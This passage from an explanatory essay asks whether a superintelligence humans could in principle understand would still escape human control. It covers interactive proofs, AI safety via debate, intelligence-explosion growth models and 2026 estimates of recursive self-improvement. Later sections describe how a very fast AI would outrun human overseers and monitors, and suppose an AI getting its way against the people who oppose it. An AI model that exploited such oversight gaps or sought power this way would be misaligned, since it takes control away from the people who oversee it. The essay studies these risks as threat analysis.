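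Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff turned this kind of questioning into a mathematical theory in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1985). In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying. The verifier can toss coins to choose questions, so the prover doesn't know the next question in advance.

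The method also works for calculations that are too long for the verifier. For example, the verifier might want the total of x + 3y + 2xy over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the total is 10. With a hundred variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ cases to add up, and the verifier would need the prover's help. Suppose the prover falsely claims that the total in the two-variable example is 12.

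1. The verifier asks the prover to add up the cases for y and leave x as a variable. The true result is 4x + 3, whose values for x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 10. A prover who has claimed 12 must give a different formula, such as 4x + 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 24, but the true value is 23. The prover now has to defend a false total for the simpler formula 5 + 13y.
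3. The prover offers 5 + 14y, whose values for y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 24 as required. The verifier picks 7 for y, which gives 103. But putting x = 5 and y = 7 into the original formula gives 96, so the verifier knows that the prover lied.

Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the prover's false formula can agree with the true one for at most one value of x. Unless the verifier picks that value, the prover must lie again in the next round. After the last round, only a single value remains, and the verifier can calculate it alone. A hundred variables take only a hundred rounds. If the verifier chooses each number from a trillion possibilities, a false claim will survive at most about once in ten billion attempts. Harder problems need curves instead of straight lines, but the curves also meet at only a few points.

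Adi Shamir used this method in *IP = PSPACE* (1992) to prove that two sets of problems are the same. IP is the set of problems whose answers a fast verifier can check by questioning a prover of unlimited power. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if it takes exponentially long. PSPACE includes the problem of who can force a win from a given position in Hex, on a board of any size, so a verifier could become almost certain that Black can force a win without learning how.

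Checking an answer this way takes much less work than running the prover's program by hand. The verifier's work grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however clever the prover is and however it reached its answer. But an honest prover may need exponential time, which no superintelligence on ordinary chips would have for a large enough problem. The question must also have an exact mathematical form, and nobody can write down a formula whose total would show whether an economic policy is wise.

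### Debate between AIs

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei tried to extend the idea to ordinary questions in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AIs defend opposite answers before a human judge. Each time one makes a claim, the other can challenge part of it, so the dispute narrows to a point small enough for the judge to decide. If both AIs play perfectly, a judge who could check only simple facts unaided could settle any question in PSPACE.

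The proposal assumes that the judge decides the last point correctly, that the debaters are about equally able and don't collude, and that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. That last assumption can fail. Beth Barnes and Christiano (2020) described arguments with so many steps that an honest debater can tell the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Judges in Ought's trial with film reviews had a related problem, because some false claims looked true in every short quotation.

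Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People answered questions about a story they couldn't read. Two language models that had read it argued for different answers and quoted from the text. The people were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But they would have understood the story if they had read it, so the experiment didn't test whether people can judge a debate about ideas they couldn't understand even with all the facts.

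Of the five senses of comprehension, checking has by far the best support, and it works even when a proof's author is far more able than the checker. People have also grasped some of what machines discovered in chess and Go, but the evidence from mathematics is only a few months old, and people can still follow the longest proofs only if someone rewrites them. None of this work makes a stronger system's next move or proof easier to predict. The evidence also comes from systems that are near human level or confined to narrow fields, mostly ones with exact rules, where people quickly learn from a lost game or a rejected proof that they have misunderstood.

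## What a bounded gap would imply for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would certainly follow once a machine could outdo people at designing machines. People who predict such an explosion usually make four separate claims, and the bounded gap contradicts only one of them. So even if we could understand everything a superintelligence could, as the argument from universality holds, it might still leave us far behind.

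| Claim | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| AI improves fast | AI systems double their capability in months rather than decades |
| AI gets very far | The doublings continue until AI does thousands or millions of times as much intellectual work as people do |
| AI becomes different in kind | AI understands things that no human could, with any amount of time and help |
| AI becomes powerful | AI can get its way against people who oppose it |

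A bounded gap rules out the claim that an AI could differ from us in kind, but the other three claims could still be true. An AI could also differ in kind without being powerful. For example, it might understand a branch of mathematics that humans never could, but improve slowly and have no influence on anything else.

### Growth without better minds

Suppose an AI's research capability is the quality of its thinking multiplied by its speed and the number of copies running. We can model a bounded gap by holding quality at the level of a good human researcher. A thousand copies that each think ten times as fast as a person then do the work of 10,000 researchers. If they work on AI, they can design faster chips and write more efficient programs that let the same chips run more copies.

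Whether this growth speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let r be the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research doubles.

If r is 1, each doubling of capability takes twice as much research as the one before, but the researchers are also twice as capable, so it takes the same time. If r is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for capability to double. Each doubling then takes four times as much research as the one before, from researchers who are only twice as capable, so it takes twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling takes only about 1.4 times as much research as the one before, so it takes about 71% as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

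The following figures assume that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Total for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 17 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 years 4 months |

Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, though at 0.8 it slows gradually enough to allow a thousandfold increase within a working life. If r stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would occur in about 41 months. Physical limits would stop growth long before that, but perhaps only after a very large increase.

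Quality stays at the human level in every row, so a ceiling on quality does not prevent acceleration. The ceiling might lower r if human-quality researchers eventually got stuck on problems that only a better mind could solve. Deutsch could not accept that such problems could exist, but Corbin could, because his claim was about understanding rather than discovery.

The value of r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, not its initial speed. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 forum post, imagines that in 2080, after 80 years of research, an AI equals all the world's AI researchers combined. Another year of work at that rate would add only an eightieth to the total, so the AI's software would take more than 50 years to double in quality. The post suggests that extra hardware is a likelier route to fast growth, because an AI with four times the hardware would be about four times as capable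 and might earn the money to buy still more.

Multiplying speed by the number of copies is a simplification, because a thousand researchers with one day each can't complete a chain of reasoning that takes one researcher a thousand days. An improvement in AI also takes time to speed up research, since someone has to test the idea and then train and deploy a new system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model. If training a new system takes three months, at most four successive rounds of training fit in a year, however fast the researchers think.

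History offers some evidence that growth can accelerate without better brains. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the human economy took to double: 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 900 years after the invention of farming, and 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Human brains changed little between the farming and industrial periods, but growth became 60 times faster.

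### Whether ideas become harder to find too quickly

Hutter also quotes an argument Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of research, and AIs running on those computers take over the research. After two years their speed doubles, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the two years' work after that in six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, which is more optimistic than any row in the table.

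Bostrom makes the same assumption in one of the models in *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that this is a strong assumption, since it makes intelligence in Bostrom's model double in 7.5 months, grow a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approach infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts growth like this needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often levels off. World population, for example, had been growing faster and faster when a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

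Bostrom supported his assumption with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposed that the doubling had taken roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the research needed to keep Moore's law going grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first.

But the same figures show that ideas can become much harder to find while r stays well above 1. Transistor numbers doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. An eighteenfold increase in research is just over four doublings, so r was about 5. This is a rough estimate, because it treats growth in yearly research as growth in the total, and because chipmakers also needed ever more expensive factories. The figures refute the assumption of constant effort, but they don't suggest that growth in chips alone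 would have faded if the chips had been doing the research.

Thorstad has a better objection to predictions about quality. In the working-paper version of his essay, Thorstad (2022) notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but that it is implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains. This objection is much weaker against an explosion in speed and copies, because twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a program, however intelligent it is. In this respect, an intelligence explosion is easier to defend if the gap is bounded.

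The philosopher David Chalmers relied more on intelligence itself in *The Singularity* (2010). Thorstad quotes him as holding that an increase in intelligence always produces a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that a fairly small advantage in ability over the average person let Turing design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing computers.

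Chalmers described a machine that would be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The bounded gap contradicts this comparison, but it is consistent with faster designers producing designs faster.

Even designers who think very fast may have to wait for slower steps in their work. Suppose nine tenths of the time spent on AI research goes into thinking and the other tenth into experiments that nobody can speed up. Researchers who think 10,000 times as fast would then finish a project only about ten times as fast. Thorstad makes this point about algorithms, and he expects energy supplies, mining and factory construction to cause similar bottlenecks.

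None of these objections depends on universality. Thorstad is willing to suppose AI could approach human intelligence, but he questions how quickly it would grow from there. So someone who believes in a bounded gap can still expect rapid growth, and someone who thinks a superintelligence would be incomprehensible can agree with Thorstad that it won't arrive suddenly.

### Estimates from 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research that economists tried to measure the effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect of a small improvement from research to better AI and back to research. It measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many tests.

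They assumed that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms had both been tripling every year. On that assumption, 1% more research leads to about 1% more efficiency, so r for efficiency is about 1. They also estimated that 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to increase research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

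They roughly estimated the actual increase at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds from about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

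With the lower figure, a 1% increase in research leads to a further increase of about 0.6%, and the effect shrinks with each pass through the loop. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, though they thought the loops were getting stronger.

The figures are so uncertain that AI research could be on either side of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues took the tripling of efficiency from a 2024 estimate, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year. If that is right and research effort was still only tripling, r is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below their estimate of 9%. But they think the fourfold gain in productivity is very likely an overestimate, and research effort may also have grown faster.

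AI is doing more of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the companies' own figures. Cunningham and colleagues write that Anthropic reported each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. But more code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries, and the hundredfold figure measures OpenAI's use of AI rather than what the AI achieves.

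Cunningham and colleagues also describe ways an acceleration could be brief. If software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, without becoming much better at other things. A hard ceiling on capability would stop capability from accelerating even if efficiency kept accelerating, but the more efficient programs would still let the same chips run more copies.

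Growth in the number of copies doesn't depend on research alone. A more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. People can interrupt this loop. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

### A day of thought that takes 27 years to retrace

Aaronson's example of a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as ours shows what this growth could mean for human oversight. In one day, it would do 10,000 days of thinking. A person would need about 27 years without sleep to retrace those thoughts, or 82 years at eight hours a day. These figures assume that the machine thinks in steps like ours, and executing its program by hand would take far longer.

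If the gap is bounded, a human overseer could understand every thought the machine has, but too late to intervene. At about 10,000 times human speed, the machine does two weeks of thinking in the two minutes the overseer takes to read a warning, and nine years of thinking while the overseer sleeps for eight hours.

More overseers would help only if they could divide the work. Keeping up with one such machine would take 10,000 people at any moment, or 30,000 in eight-hour shifts, and each would see only a fragment of the reasoning, as the judges did in Ought's trial. A company could have 300 people read a random 1% of the reasoning, but they would probably miss anything that appeared only once. Each doubling of the machine's speed or number of copies would also double the amount to read. After ten doublings, one person working nonstop would need about 28,000 years to retrace one day of reasoning.

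Hutter describes a similar future for people who watch a society of accelerating AIs from outside. For a while they can record what happens and study it in slow motion, but they fall further behind, and eventually their equipment can't record it at all. If everything in the AIs' world speeds up equally, the AIs notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. Hutter therefore distinguishes a speed explosion, in which the same thinking happens faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which the thinking gets better.

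He assumes the physical Church-Turing thesis, as Aaronson does, but doesn't infer that people could understand such a society. He thinks they could in one special case, very close to the bounded gap, where intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already near it. The AIs would then differ from us only in speed and information, and people could follow a slow-motion recording for as long as they could make one.

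Hutter gives a reason to think intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, nobody can play better than a player who never loses. He and Legg defined intelligence more generally as average success at achieving goals across all kinds of environments, with more weight on simple ones. The highest score on their scale belongs to an ideal agent called AIXI, which no computer could run. Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near the top, but he can't rule it out. He also notes that a tiny difference in score might still decide who wins a competition, as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

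*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) likewise notes that a large difference in speed would make it very hard for people to control an AI. People would still have some advantages, because the physical world doesn't speed up with the machine. A chemical experiment that takes a day would seem to the machine to take 27 years. Overseers can also require their approval before the machine acts outside its computer, and they can ask for a proof or test result that they can check without understanding the rest of its work. They can refuse permission without retracing 27 years of thought, but if they refuse everything they haven't had time to understand, they lose most of the benefit of a fast machine.

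### Power between minds of the same kind

*Greg Egan and the SIAI?* is an online discussion of Egan's attitude to the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of self-improving AI. One participant quotes Egan's remarks about the Amiga and the notebook to explain why Egan "isn't that worried". Those remarks are about what people could understand, not about danger, so the participant, rather than Egan, may have made the connection between the two.

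The participant then objects that Egan should try telling this to the Aztecs or the inhabitants of Hispaniola. The Taíno of Hispaniola had the same kind of minds as the Spaniards who arrived with Columbus in 1492, and could have learned to build Spanish ships and guns. Within about 50 years, disease, forced labour and violence had killed most of the Taíno.

The example is an imperfect comparison with AI. Disease caused a large share of the deaths, and resistance to smallpox isn't a form of knowledge. In Mexico, the Spaniards also had tens of thousands of local allies against the Aztecs. But the example does show that being able to understand an opponent eventually is little protection for people who don't have the time. To infer safety from a bounded gap, we must also assume that people would have enough time to learn what the AI knows before it could use that knowledge against them.

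Some people also argue that AI will never become very powerful because large problems are too difficult. The writer Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows steeply enough with the mind's intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. The essayist Gwern answers in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself, which would give it an equally intelligent successor for almost no effort.

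Gwern also argues that a slight advantage can have large effects if it applies repeatedly. The 2016 chess program Komodo should score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, based on their ratings. If that means winning 94% of games, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Competition between companies or armies involves many more than five rounds, although it rarely has such clear rules.

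Copying might matter even more than skill. A person needs at least 15 years of training to become a Go champion, and very few who try succeed, but anyone with a program as good as a champion can copy it to another computer at once. Gwern thinks billions of human-level minds running on ordinary devices would transform society even if none of them could solve a problem that people can't.

His essay ends with a parable in which two worms, with 302 neurons each, discuss whether far more intelligent creatures could exist. The sceptical worm says that worms are Turing-complete, so they could compute anything such a creature could. A week later, builders flatten the worms' compost heap to make way for houses. A defender of the bounded gap can reply that people, unlike worms, can reason abstractly and could learn to read the builders' plans. But if learning to read them took 27 years, people would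 not understand the plans before the heap was flattened.
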